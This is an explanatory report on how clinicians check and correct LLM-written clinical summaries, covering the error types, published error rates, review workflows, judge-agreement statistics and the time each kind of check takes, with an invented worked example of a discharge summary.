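# Expert review of AI-generated clinical summaries: time costs and workflow design

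## AI-written clinical summaries and the errors they contain

In expert review of AI-generated clinical summaries, an expert compares each summary with the patient's record and corrects any errors. The summaries are written by a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text and able to write and judge it. The LLM works from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's computer system for patients' notes, results and orders. The EHR entries behind a summary are called its source record.

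Hospitals want AI-written summaries because patient records have become very long. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which clinical notes grew 60% longer over a decade, and another in which physicians spent more than five minutes reviewing each patient's chart. But the physician who acts on a summary is still responsible for verifying it, which takes up some of the time the summary was supposed to save. How much time this takes depends partly on the type of document and the errors it tends to contain.

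### What goes in, what comes out and who relies on it

A patient's next clinicians use the discharge summary to learn what happened in hospital and what must be done next. Goldsmith, of Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust in London, lists test results, diagnoses, management and follow-up among its contents. According to Stanford (2026), a doctor who writes one by hand has to find all of this across the EHR, about 80% of which is free text, and may have to condense weeks of detail. The usual reader is an outpatient doctor who did not see the patient in hospital and may have no other account of the stay. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, cite a study in which patients with no summary had a 79% higher rate of readmission within seven days. This is only an association, since a hospital that doesn't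 finish its summaries may have other problems with its care.

A pre-visit chart summary prepares a clinician to see a patient. The source record can cover years of notes from several departments, and the clinician who requests the summary is also the one who reads it. Chart Hero, which Penn Medicine built for its own clinicians, runs in a sidebar of the EHR and answers questions about the patient they are about to see. The clinician can open the original notes at any time, but uses the summary to avoid reading them all.

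The source record for a visit note is usually a transcript. Software called an AI scribe records the consultation, and an LLM turns the transcript into a note for the clinician to sign. The clinician can check the draft against the transcript and their own memory of the visit, but colleagues who read the note later have neither. The signed note becomes part of the patient's record, so an error in it can pass into any later summary that draws on it.

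### Hallucinations, inaccuracies and omissions

Williams and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had emergency doctors look for three types of error in summaries of emergency visits. The paper's examples show how these types differ.

A hallucination is a statement that has no basis in the source record. One summary listed follow-up appointments with rheumatology and neurology, although the emergency doctor's note mentioned neither. An inaccuracy misreports something in the source record. Another summary gave the result of a patient's HINTS exam as positive when it was negative. The exam is a set of eye-movement tests that helps to tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem. An omission is clinically important information that the summary leaves out. One summary didn't mention the concern that the patient had taken an overdose of Tylenol.

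Williams and colleagues separated inaccuracies from hallucinations by checking whether the correct value appeared anywhere in the original note. If it did, the error was an inaccuracy. Many researchers do not make this distinction, and some count direct contradictions of the record as hallucinations, so one study's "hallucination rate" can include errors that another reports separately. Omissions are even less clear-cut, because the reviewer has to decide what was important enough to include. The UCSF reviewers initially agreed on 95.8% of judgements about inaccuracies, 93.6% about hallucinations and 91.9% about omissions.

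An error rate does not measure how much harm the errors could do. If a model adds standard advice about when to return to hospital that is not in the doctor's note, that is a hallucination, but the advice may well be sound. A single wrong word about a diagnosis, however, can change a patient's treatment. Researchers have mostly counted errors without grading their severity. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed reporting checklist for this field, cites a review in which only one of 30 studies of medical summarisation analysed the risks to patients.

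### Counting errors sentence by sentence

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, ran 18 experiments of 25 consultation transcripts each. The experiments mostly varied the prompt or the sequence of steps that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, used to turn a transcript into a visit note. Nearly all the transcripts came from a public set of mock primary care consultations. The experiments produced 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences.

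The researchers recruited 50 doctors. Two of them compared every sentence of a note with the transcript and labelled as a hallucination any sentence for which they found no evidence. They then marked each clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise.

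The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences, or 1.47% of those in the notes, and rated 84 of them (44%) as major. They found 1,712 omissions, or 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, and rated 286 of them (16.7%) as major. Because these rates have different denominators, a fairer comparison is per note, with about 0.19 major hallucinations and 0.64 major omissions. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be rated major, but major omissions were more than three times as common.

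Fabrications, meaning content with no evidence in the transcript, made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were what Asgari et al. call negations, in which the note denies a clinically relevant fact. Many of these negations would count as inaccuracies under the UCSF definition. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, where colleagues and patients look for instructions.

The averages also combine set-ups with very different error rates. When the researchers had the model extract a list of facts before writing, 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. With their best structured prompt, 25 notes contained one major hallucination and ten major omissions. Another set-up produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. An error rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and source material, so a hospital cannot assume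 that a published figure will hold for its own tool.

Results may well be worse elsewhere, because a transcript of one consultation is short and self-contained compared with the record of a hospital stay. All the authors also worked for Tortus AI, and they started from the prompts in the company's own product. However, when clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts, reviewers found slightly more hallucinations than in the model's notes, though fewer omissions.

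### Why a low rate per sentence can mean many flawed summaries

A 1.47% rate of hallucinated sentences can affect many notes, because the notes averaged about 29 sentences each and one bad sentence is enough to make a note wrong. If every sentence has the same probability *p* of containing a hallucination and errors occur independently, the share of notes with at least one hallucination is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *n* is the number of sentences. With *p* at 0.0147 and *n* at 29, that share is about 35%. For major hallucinations alone, it is about 17%. At the same overall rate, 59% of 60-sentence documents would contain at least one hallucination.

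These figures are probably too high for the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, because real errors cluster in some notes and leave more of the others without errors. The fact-extraction experiment alone produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total, in one-eighteenth of the notes. Clustering doesn't help reviewers much, because they can't know in advance which notes have no errors.

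The UCSF study by Williams and colleagues, now mainly of historical interest, counted errors per summary. The researchers had GPT-4, in the same June 2023 generation that Asgari and colleagues used, summarize the doctor's notes from 100 emergency visits. The notes had a median length of about 800 words and the summaries 235. Reviewers found inaccuracies in 10% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and omissions in 47%. Only 33% had no errors. For the older GPT-3.5-turbo, the error-free share was 10%. The tasks in the two studies were different, but much of the gap between 1.47% and 42% comes from the change of denominator.

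The 42% figure also overstates the problem somewhat. UCSF had removed identifying details from the notes before the study, and 15 of the hallucinations came from the model filling the gaps. Others were follow-up instructions or return precautions that were often appropriate for the patient. Without these, 47% of the GPT-4 summaries would have been free of errors.

An attending physician then scored each GPT-4 error for potential harm from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The mean was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more, the level for possible permanent harm. The highest score, a 6, was for a summary that attributed vertigo to a likely stroke when the patient had a migraine. The model had again filled in removed text. Of the other two summaries, one omitted a stroke alert and the other omitted an eye pressure measurement. The low mean suggests that the typical error is minor, but a reviewer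 mostly needs to catch the rare, high-scoring ones.

Later comparisons with human writers gave mixed results. Williams also led *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), in which 22 attending physicians judged discharge narratives without knowing whether a physician or an LLM had written them. They rated the LLM's narratives similar in quality to the physicians' but found more errors in them. The potential for harm was low in both. In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, blinded reviewers preferred the LLM's one-line summary in 50.5% of cases and the physician's in 38.4%.

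### Summarisers built into the health record

Hospitals can now get summarisers from their EHR suppliers. In 2026, two groups published evaluations of summarisers from Epic, a large American EHR company.

Kahl and colleagues tested a chart summariser at UC San Diego Health before its launch. In August and September 2024, ten physicians tried it on recent patient records and commented on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme and counted 71 instances of praise for accurate or relevant content, 46 complaints of missing information, 20 of confusing information and five of hallucinated or erroneous content.

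One of those five concerned a patient with aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. According to the physician's comment, the stenosis was severe in the cardiology note but moderate in the summary. Kahl and colleagues call this a hallucination, but under the definitions above it is an inaccuracy because the correct word was in the source record. Severity affects whether and when to treat the valve, so the mistake could have affected the patient's care even though the rest of the sentence was right.

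These counts are not error rates, because the physicians commented on what they noticed and did not have to check each summary against all the notes behind it. They probably missed some errors of every type, especially omissions, which a reader can't detect from the summary alone. Still, other studies found a similar pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians scored AI summaries of 62 patients' charts. They rated 84% of the summaries highly for accuracy but 45% negatively for omissions. In a Stanford pilot of AI-drafted discharge summaries, missing information was the most common error at 25%, compared with 20% for factual mistakes and 2% for made-up content, according to epocrates.

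Some of the San Diego omissions occurred because the model never received the relevant notes. The tool used the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which could handle only 8,192 tokens (small pieces of text) of input and output combined. One physician complained that it could summarise only two notes. In other cases the model received the note but left out the fact, such as one patient's assessment for a kidney transplant. Newer models can handle far more text, which should reduce the first kind of omission more than the second.

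The other evaluation suggests that selection remains a problem in practice. In August 2026 Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, posted a preprint on Epic's IP Insights, which summarises the records of hospital patients. They examined 706 summaries across seven hospitals, and Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the tool used an average of 5.8% of each patient's available notes. A fact that appears only in an unused note cannot reach the summary, but hospital notes repeat one another a good deal, so the tool did not necessarily lose 94% of the useful information.

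The Mount Sinai researchers also built an automated detector that splits a summary into single facts and checks them for hallucinations. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about seven per summary. Yesil Science overstates the result by treating every flagged fact as a fabrication. Physicians checked the detector on only five summaries and agreed with it on 96.95% of 295 facts, disagreeing on nine. If all nine were false alarms and the five summaries were typical, roughly a quarter of the flags would be wrong.

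Even with that allowance, the rate is several times the 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found. Counting facts instead of sentences should have lowered the rate, since a sentence can contain several facts. The longer, messier source record is a plausible reason for the difference, though the two groups used different tools and counting methods.

The researchers ran the tool twice to produce 385 pairs of summaries, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. A clinician's check of one version may therefore not hold for the next. Many of the clinicians surveyed seemed wary of the tool. Although 97.8% found it easy to use, only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification.

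### When experts review summaries

Experts check summaries on several occasions, and the amount of work varies greatly between them. The most thorough method is a full check, in which an expert compares every statement with the source record and searches the record for information the summary omits. In a draft review, a clinician reads and edits an AI-written draft before signing it.

Researchers need full checks when they build a labelled dataset. Typically, more than one clinician judges each statement, and they then resolve any disagreements. The labels serve as an answer key for measuring other models, prompts or automated checkers. Asgari and colleagues paid their doctors £5 per note for this work. No patient's care depends on the result that day, so the reviewers can take as long as the budget allows.

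Hospitals have to decide whether a tool is good enough before they launch it. The San Diego physicians did this using comments instead of full checks. *From Flood to Focus* (2026) describes Inova Health System's phased validation of Epic's Inpatient Insights, apparently the same product that Mount Sinai studied. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* trial randomises 284 outpatient physicians to either receive a chart summariser or work as usual for 90 days before the system-wide launch. Its stated goal is to reduce physicians' mental load, which a tool could do while still making errors that nobody counts.

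Once the tool is in use, the clinician who signs a draft also reviews it. This draft review covers every document instead of a sample. The signer often knows the patient, which helps, but has other patients waiting and rarely has time to reread the whole record. Any corrections go straight into the document that the next clinician will read.

Hospitals can also audit summaries afterwards, as the Mount Sinai researchers did. Auditors can check a sample in full or use software to examine hundreds of summaries at once. This can reveal patterns that no individual signer would see, such as a tool drawing on only a small share of the notes, or errors rising after the vendor changes the model. A colleague may already have acted on a faulty summary before the audit finds it, so auditors also need a way to correct the record and tell the clinicians treating the patient.

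## How an expert checks and corrects a summary

Research groups organise a full check in different ways, but their methods fit into one sequence.

### The steps of a full check

The reviewer starts by reading the source record, ideally before the summary. This gives them their own view of what mattered during the stay, which they will need when they look for omissions.

The reviewer then splits the summary into single claims, because a sentence can be partly right and partly wrong, which one label can't express. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked 13,290 statements from human-written and LLM-written summaries of 100 hospital stays. For the LLM-written summaries, pairs of clinicians agreed on 88.5% of single claims and 84.7% of whole sentences. Software can do the splitting, but it makes mistakes. In one case it combined a list of tests with a list of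 findings and produced the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, which the test cannot show. The reviewer therefore also needs to see the original sentence.

Next, the reviewer searches the record for every mention of a fact, since clinicians often copy old text into new notes and the first match may be out of date. For example, a summary can match a note exactly but be wrong because it gives last week's blood result as the current one.

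The reviewer can now label each statement. Chung and colleagues used three labels: Supported if the notes fully backed the statement, Not Supported if the notes contradicted it or backed only part of it, and Not Addressed if the notes didn't mention it. A Not Supported statement is roughly an inaccuracy, and a Not Addressed statement is roughly a hallucination, unless a clinician deliberately added it.

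Reviewers also need rules about acceptable wording. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) compared clinicians' labels on visit notes with those of a model judge, an LLM that assesses LLM-written text. Even after adjudication, 75 of the judge's hallucination flags were false alarms, mostly about ordinary clinical rewording such as "bilateral" for a plural. The labelling guideline in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) avoids some disputes by allowing general medical advice. Reviewers following it also mark the shortest stretch of text that contains the error, so the correct part of the sentence can stay.

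To find omissions, the reviewer goes back through the record and asks what the next clinician would need to know. Experts often disagree about this. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians each judged 500 possible omissions that two automated systems had proposed for 25 hospital stays. At least one clinician accepted 224 of them as clinically meaningful, but both accepted only 88. They rejected possible omissions more often because the fact was unimportant than because the summary already contained it. A hospital could reduce these disagreements by deciding beforehand what every summary must include, such as changes to medication.

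The reviewer then grades the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, and edits the text. They should change as little as possible and keep the original version, so that others can see what was wrong.

Finally, a second reviewer repeats the check independently, and the two resolve their differences. Chung and colleagues had three clinicians label every statement and used the majority label. For 478 statements, all three chose different labels, so two more physicians reviewed those, with another to break ties.

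Majority voting removes individual slips, but it can also overrule the only reviewer who caught a real error. The clinicians in this study seldom all agreed that a statement was wrong. Among single claims from LLM-written summaries that at least one clinician labelled Not Supported, average agreement was 34%. A two-to-one split counts as 33% agreement, because only one of the three possible pairs of reviewers matches.

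Going back to the evidence is a safer way to settle disagreements. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, researchers ruled on each of 430 discrepancies between the clinicians and the model judge. The researchers could side with either, decide that both were wrong, or drop the item as too uncertain. They dropped 19 items.

### A worked example

The following note and summary are invented. The note is the whole source record:

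> Day 5, general medicine. 71-year-old woman admitted with right lower lobe pneumonia. History of atrial fibrillation and type 2 diabetes. Treated with intravenous ceftriaxone for three days, then oral amoxicillin. Needed oxygen until day 3; saturation now 95% on room air. Creatinine rose from 80 to 140 µmol/L on day 2, so metformin stopped. Creatinine 118 today. Eating and drinking well, walking to the bathroom unaided. Plan: home today with daughter, who will stay for a week. Amoxicillin for three more days. Continue apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Do not restart metformin until the GP has repeated kidney function tests in one week. Chest X-ray in six weeks to confirm that the pneumonia has cleared.

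An LLM produces this summary:

> A 71-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and type 2 diabetes came into hospital with right lower lobe pneumonia. She had three days of intravenous ceftriaxone, then oral amoxicillin, which she should take for three more days. She should continue apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily. She has a respiratory clinic appointment in two weeks and should have a chest X-ray in six weeks.

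The reviewer splits the four sentences into ten statements: four in the first sentence, three in the second, one in the third and two in the last. Eight match the note. The table shows the reviewer's decisions, including one about a fact that isn't in the summary.

| Item | Evidence in the note | Decision | Possible harm | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight statements | All present and matching | Supported | None | None |
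| Continue apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily | The dose is 5 mg twice daily | Inaccuracy | Major: half the intended dose of a drug that prevents strokes | Change 2.5 mg to 5 mg |
| Respiratory clinic appointment in two weeks | None | Hallucination | Minor: a wasted phone call | Delete |
| Metformin stopped until the GP repeats kidney tests | Stated in the plan, with the reason earlier in the note | Omission | Major: the patient may restart the drug too soon | Add |

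The apixaban error is easy to miss because 2.5 mg is a real dose, which doctors give to some older patients with poor kidney function. The clinic appointment is also plausible, and it appears in the same sentence as a correct statement about the X-ray. Before deleting the appointment, the reviewer should ask the ward whether somebody booked it without writing it down.

A second reviewer agrees on all three errors but rates the appointment as major, because the GP might leave the X-ray for the clinic to arrange. The first reviewer accepts this. The second reviewer also suggests adding that the patient had needed oxygen, but they decide that the GP can manage without it. With no booking on the ward's system, they agree on this text:

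> A 71-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and type 2 diabetes came into hospital with right lower lobe pneumonia. She had three days of intravenous ceftriaxone, then oral amoxicillin, which she should take for three more days. She should continue apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Her kidney function worsened during the stay, so the team stopped metformin. She should not restart it until her GP has repeated kidney function tests in one week. She should have a chest X-ray in six weeks.

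### An early method: checking one element at a time

Researchers were already checking summaries in this way before hospitals adopted LLMs. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (2023), Adams, Zucker and Elhadad studied 29 summaries of hospital stays by patients with HIV, who often have complicated records. An older type of language model had written the summaries from 703 notes in total.

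The researchers first highlighted about 27 "elements" in each summary, such as a diagnosis, a drug or a follow-up plan. Six clinicians then checked the elements, using a screen that let them search all the patient's notes for a term. If an element did not appear in the notes, they labelled it "Not in Notes". If it did appear, they decided whether the summary had its details right, had them wrong ("Incorrect") or left out something important about it ("Missing").

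The clinicians found a mistake in 18% of elements: 11% were Incorrect, 4% Not in Notes and 3% Missing. They graded the Incorrect and Missing errors, marking as "Critical" those that could harm the patient's present or future treatment. They rated 57% of Incorrect errors and 37% of Missing errors as Critical. Their reasons were usually specific to the patient, so it would be difficult to grade harm from the type of error alone.

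"Incorrect" and "Not in Notes" correspond closely to inaccuracy and hallucination, but "Missing" is narrower than omission because it covers only missing details about something already in the summary. In the worked example, the summary never mentions metformin, so the clinicians would have had no element to attach that error to. The low figure for "Missing" therefore doesn't mean omissions were rare.

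### CliniCIRCA: correcting errors and testing a judge

Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCIRCA*, used one round of expert review both to correct a model's output and to test a model used as a judge. Their system turns a discharge summary into a timeline, then into a shorter summary arranged by date. They tested it on 52 discharge summaries for patients with a psychiatric diagnosis. The summaries came from MIMIC-III, a public set of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted 15,891 events, about 306 per document, and gave each a date or a label such as "before admission".

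Two annotators compared every event with the discharge summary beside it on the screen. They checked the date, the label, the meaning and whether the event had any basis in the text, and they recorded anything missing. They discussed errors with two psychiatric clinicians over six sessions and corrected every error the group confirmed. This produced 52 verified timelines that other researchers can use as references. The clinicians guided the process and settled difficult cases, but they did not check all 15,891 events themselves.

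The group confirmed 629 errors, or 3.96% of events. Of these, 608 were timing errors, such as a wrong date range or a long-standing medication listed as if it began on admission. The other 21 included seven hallucinations and one missing event. The rate is low, but the task was easier than summarising a whole stay, since the model worked from one document and the goal was to keep everything in it.

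A second Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the same events. The annotators had checked every event, whether or not the judge flagged it, so the researchers could see what the judge missed. The judge reported 602 timing errors and the annotators 608, but these similar totals are misleading. The annotators found 175 cases in which the first model had given too specific a time to a patient's existing medication or basic details, and the judge missed 169 of them.

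The researchers then had annotators review the 52 shorter summaries. These reviews were less independent of the judge, because the annotators saw a list of its flags and could reject any that were not mistakes. They could also edit the summary, and the software kept the original. They upheld 39 of the judge's 262 flags. One summary had 100 flags, of which they upheld five.

The judge was better at ranking the summaries from most to least flawed, so it could be useful for triage, letting experts spend most of their time on the worst summaries. But because the annotators started from its list, they may have overlooked errors that it missed. The scoring rules also excluded omissions, so this stage was not a full check.

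### Why agreement figures can differ so much

For the timelines, Zhang and colleagues report two measures of agreement between the judge and the human reviewers, both calculated from the same labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.655, which suggests moderately good agreement, while Gwet's AC1 was 0.972, which looks almost perfect.

Both measures compare the observed agreement, *P*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ, using the formula (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), but they estimate *P*ₑ differently. Based on a back-calculation from the published figures, the judge and the humans both flagged about 420 events, only one side flagged about 415, and neither flagged the remaining 15,056 or so. Observed agreement was therefore about 97.4%.

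Kappa compares the actual agreement with the agreement expected if each side assigned labels at random, but at its usual rate. Each side called about 96% of events correct, so they would agree about 92.4% of the time by chance. That leaves at most 7.6 percentage points of improvement over chance. The judge's actual agreement was 97.4%, or 5 points above chance, so kappa is (0.974 − 0.924) / (1 − 0.924), or about 0.66.

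AC1 assumes that reviewers guess only on the few cases they find difficult. It estimates chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of events that the two sides flagged. With *q* at about 4%, chance agreement is only 7.6%, and AC1 is (0.974 − 0.076) / (1 − 0.076), or 0.972.

AC1 avoids penalising reviewers just because errors are rare, but it is a poor measure of whether they can find errors. A judge that never flagged anything would have scored about 0.96 on AC1 here, and zero on kappa. Positive agreement, which leaves out the events that both sides called correct, is more useful, and it was 0.669. The judge found about two-thirds of the errors, and about a third of its flags were wrong.

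### What different reviewers can judge

The clinician who treated the patient knows things that are not in the record, and so can confirm some statements that nobody else can verify. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to compare physicians' discharge summaries for 200 hospital stays with the earlier notes. The LLM found support for only 18.8% of the 33,522 facts in the summaries. The rest may still be correct, since a physician may be recording a decision made that morning or a conversation with the family. The records came from MIMIC-III, which lacks most notes from outside intensive care, so a hospital's full record would probably support more of the facts.

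A clinician from outside the treating team can judge whether the record supports a statement and whether the summary makes sense to somebody who has never met the patient. They also have no stake in the original notes, which is why *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* did not let clinicians rate a summary if they had written it or the notes it was based on. But an outsider can't always tell a hallucination from a fact that nobody wrote down, so they need a way to ask the treating team.

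The effect of seniority is less clear. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) found no significant difference between junior and senior physicians' scores on its rating form, but the comparison covered only 48 summaries. Specialists can also disagree with each other. When 15 surgeons rated summaries for *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, the estimates of how consistently they scored were very uncertain. Of their 35 lowest marks for correctness, 26 went to cases that at first appeared to have wrong dates.

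A clinical informatics specialist, who works on how hospital systems store and use patient data, is better placed to explain why an error occurred. They can check whether the model received the relevant notes (at San Diego it sometimes did not), whether a date refers to the event or to the note, and whether a sentence came from a template. Six of the supposed hallucinations in *Objectify, Don't Delete* were mistakes in transcribing speech or identifying the speaker, including a nonexistent dose of the drug Lasix. Unless the specialist is also a clinician, someone else has to judge how much an error matters to the patient.

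If a summary is for patients or their families, they should review it too. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, Han asked paediatric cardiologists to rate summaries for accuracy and parents to rate them for readability. Both groups also rated helpfulness, and the parents gave higher scores than the doctors.

### When the source record is wrong

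A full check shows whether a summary agrees with the record, but the record itself can be wrong. Chung and colleagues point out that an error can remain in old notes after a clinician has corrected it in a newer one. A reviewer who finds the old note first may mark a false statement as supported.

If the patient in the worked example also had an admission note listing apixaban 2.5 mg, the summary's dose would have some support. The reviewer should put the conflicting entries in date order, look for a reason for the change, and then check the prescription. If the conflict remains, they should ask the treating clinician or the pharmacist instead of choosing the dose that seems more likely. If nobody can answer in time, the summary should state that the dose is uncertain.

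Text copied accurately from an earlier note can still mislead. In the study by Adams and colleagues, one summary repeated word for word an instruction to rest, but by discharge the patient was gravely ill. The clinicians marked it as Incorrect.

Errors are harder to spot when no other note contradicts them. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested what happens when an AI tool adds a doubtful diagnosis to the record. For 300 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, they had an LLM edit a note to mention, as a possibility, a diagnosis absent from the record. A second LLM then summarised the stay. The added diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of summaries when it was a condition that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. Summaries that included the diagnosis nearly always still described it as a possibility, and standard quality scores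 did not detect the change.

A clinician on the research team examined 24 of these cases and judged that 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of the 14 had reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. A reviewer who only looked for a matching passage would have approved all seven. The sample was small, only one clinician reviewed it, and the researchers used fairly small open models that hospitals may not choose.

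If a diagnosis could change treatment, the reviewer needs to check the test result or examination that supports it, not just the sentence in the note that mentions it. If there is no such result or examination, the treating clinician should correct both the note and the summary.

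## How long a full check takes

Published times for checking one clinical summary range from about 10 minutes to an hour and a half. Reviewers' tasks differed between studies, and none of the times covers a full check, from reading the record to correcting the text. A hospital planning its own checks therefore needs to know which steps each figure covers.

### The 92-minute figure

The longest time comes from a 2024 study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Mendel, a healthcare AI company. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3 each to write 500-word summaries of 50 detailed medical notes, for a total of 100 summaries. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* reports that a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one summary. At that speed, one clinician would need about 153 hours to label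 all 100.

The labels separated errors by the part of the record concerned, such as the patient's history or medication instructions, and covered faulty reasoning and events in the wrong order. The researchers also counted information that was too general, which they found in 97 of the 100 summaries. To spot this, a clinician has to check whether each statement has lost an important detail, as well as whether it is wrong.

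Reviewers also had many errors to record. MedCity News' *How Often Do LLMs Hallucinate When Producing Medical Summaries?* (2024) reports 444 for GPT-4o and 325 for Llama-3, or nearly eight per summary. A press release from Mendel (2024) gives much smaller numbers, including 21 "medical event" inconsistencies for GPT-4o, and TechTarget's *Framework to help detect healthcare AI hallucinations* repeats that figure as a count of errors. It is more likely a count of summaries, since Clinical Trials Arena reports that 21 of the GPT-4o summaries contained incorrect information.

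Mendel sells Hypercube, a product that detects hallucinations. The company's paper, *Faithfulness Hallucination Detection in Healthcare AI*, proposes using Hypercube before expert review, and a longer human check strengthens the case for buying it. The 92-minute figure may still be right, but other groups report much shorter times. Hypercube found some hallucinations that the experts had missed, but it also tended to flag too many, so experts would spend part of the time it saved rejecting false alarms.

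### Marking every hallucination in a short summary

In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) report that two annotators each worked 70 hours to label the same 200 summaries, an average of 21 minutes per summary. Both were sixth-year medical students in Germany who were already working in a hospital.

The summaries were discharge instructions for patients, 100 written by doctors and 100 by LLMs. The annotators compared each one with only the section of the discharge note that describes what happened during the stay. They marked the exact words that the section didn't support and gave each marked passage one of 11 labels. Nine labels were for types of unsupported fact, including conditions, procedures, medications, times, locations, numbers and names. The other two were for contradicted and incorrect facts.

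Work at this level of detail is slow because a single adjective can be an error. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote "mild pneumonia" when the source gave no severity, so "mild" needed its own label. The annotators practised on 12 summaries, then worked separately and met to agree on a final set of labels.

Each annotator spent 30 hours labelling the doctor-written summaries and six hours discussing them. The LLM-written summaries took 20 hours to label and four to discuss. Labelling took 18 minutes per doctor-written summary and 12 per LLM-written one. The labelling and discussion hours add up to 60, so the headline figure of 70 may also include training or the separate task of marking missing facts.

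Two people did the work, so the staff time was twice the elapsed time. Including discussion, it came to about 43 minutes for each doctor-written summary and 29 for each LLM-written one. The second annotator made a difference to the result. In the LLM-written summaries, both annotators had independently found only 59% of the hallucinations on the final list. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* reused the protocol with two clinicians labeling the summaries from its main model, but only one for two smaller models because of limited resources.

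Hegselmann and colleagues also saved time by using only one section of each patient's notes. That section averaged 552 words, compared with about 2,100 for all the available notes, and they excluded any section longer than 4,000 characters (about 730 words). Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries* that they couldn't expect annotators to review all of a patient's notes. However, a true statement counts as unsupported if its evidence is elsewhere in the record, which probably inflated the number of unsupported facts counted in the doctor-written summaries.

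### Scoring a summary

Physicians can work through a longer source in less time if they only have to score the summary. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* introduced the PDSQI-9, a form for rating nine qualities of an LLM-written summary. Physicians judge whether the summary is accurate, thorough, useful, well organised, easy to understand and brief, and whether it cites the original notes, combines them into a picture of the patient's condition, and avoids stigmatising language. They score most of these qualities from 1 to 5.

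The researchers prepared 200 summaries, each covering three to five notes about one patient. They told the models to make mistakes in many of them so that the scores would vary. Five junior and two senior physicians completed 779 ratings. Several physicians rated the same summaries, although the paper describes the ratings as 779 summaries.

The median length was 2,971 words for a patient's notes and 329 words for a summary. Junior physicians took a median of 10.93 minutes per rating, including reading the notes, and senior physicians took 9.82 minutes. The middle half of the junior physicians' times ranged from about 8 to 15 minutes.

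Just reading notes and a summary of median length would take about 13 minutes at 250 words a minute. The typical physician must therefore have read faster or skimmed, with little time left to look up individual statements. That is reasonable for giving an overall score, but it isn't a full check.

A single physician's score is also not very reliable. The physicians' agreement on accuracy was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper's higher reliability figure of 0.867 applies to the average of several physicians' scores. Five junior physicians working at the median speed would need about 55 minutes in total to produce such an average, and the average still wouldn't show which statements need correcting.

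Reviewing LLM summaries of medical research took slightly longer. In *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023), three freelancers answered questions about the summaries' accuracy and writing quality. They averaged 15–20 minutes per item when the summary covered one document and 10–15 minutes when it covered several.

### Writing a rubric and reusing it

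In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write rubrics, lists of criteria for a good note, so that a model could score the notes. The rubrics covered 823 cases, each a segment of a real or invented consultation. The team tested this method at Canvas Medical, an EHR company, on its AI scribe, Hyperscribe.

For each case, a clinician read the patient's background and the transcript (median length 419 words), then picked the best and worst of three to five AI-written notes. The clinician then wrote the rubric's criteria, typically about five, and weighted each by clinical importance. A note's score was the weighted share of criteria that the model judge found it met. To test the rubric, the researchers ran the judge three times on both the best and worst notes. They accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was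 above the worst note's highest.

The clinicians spent 919 hours on this work over five months and produced 3,108 accepted rubrics. That is 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. The 919 hours include time spent on rubrics that failed the test, nearly half of the 5,797 the clinicians wrote. The researchers used only 1,646 of the accepted rubrics, two for each case, which works out to about 33 minutes of clinician time per rubric used.

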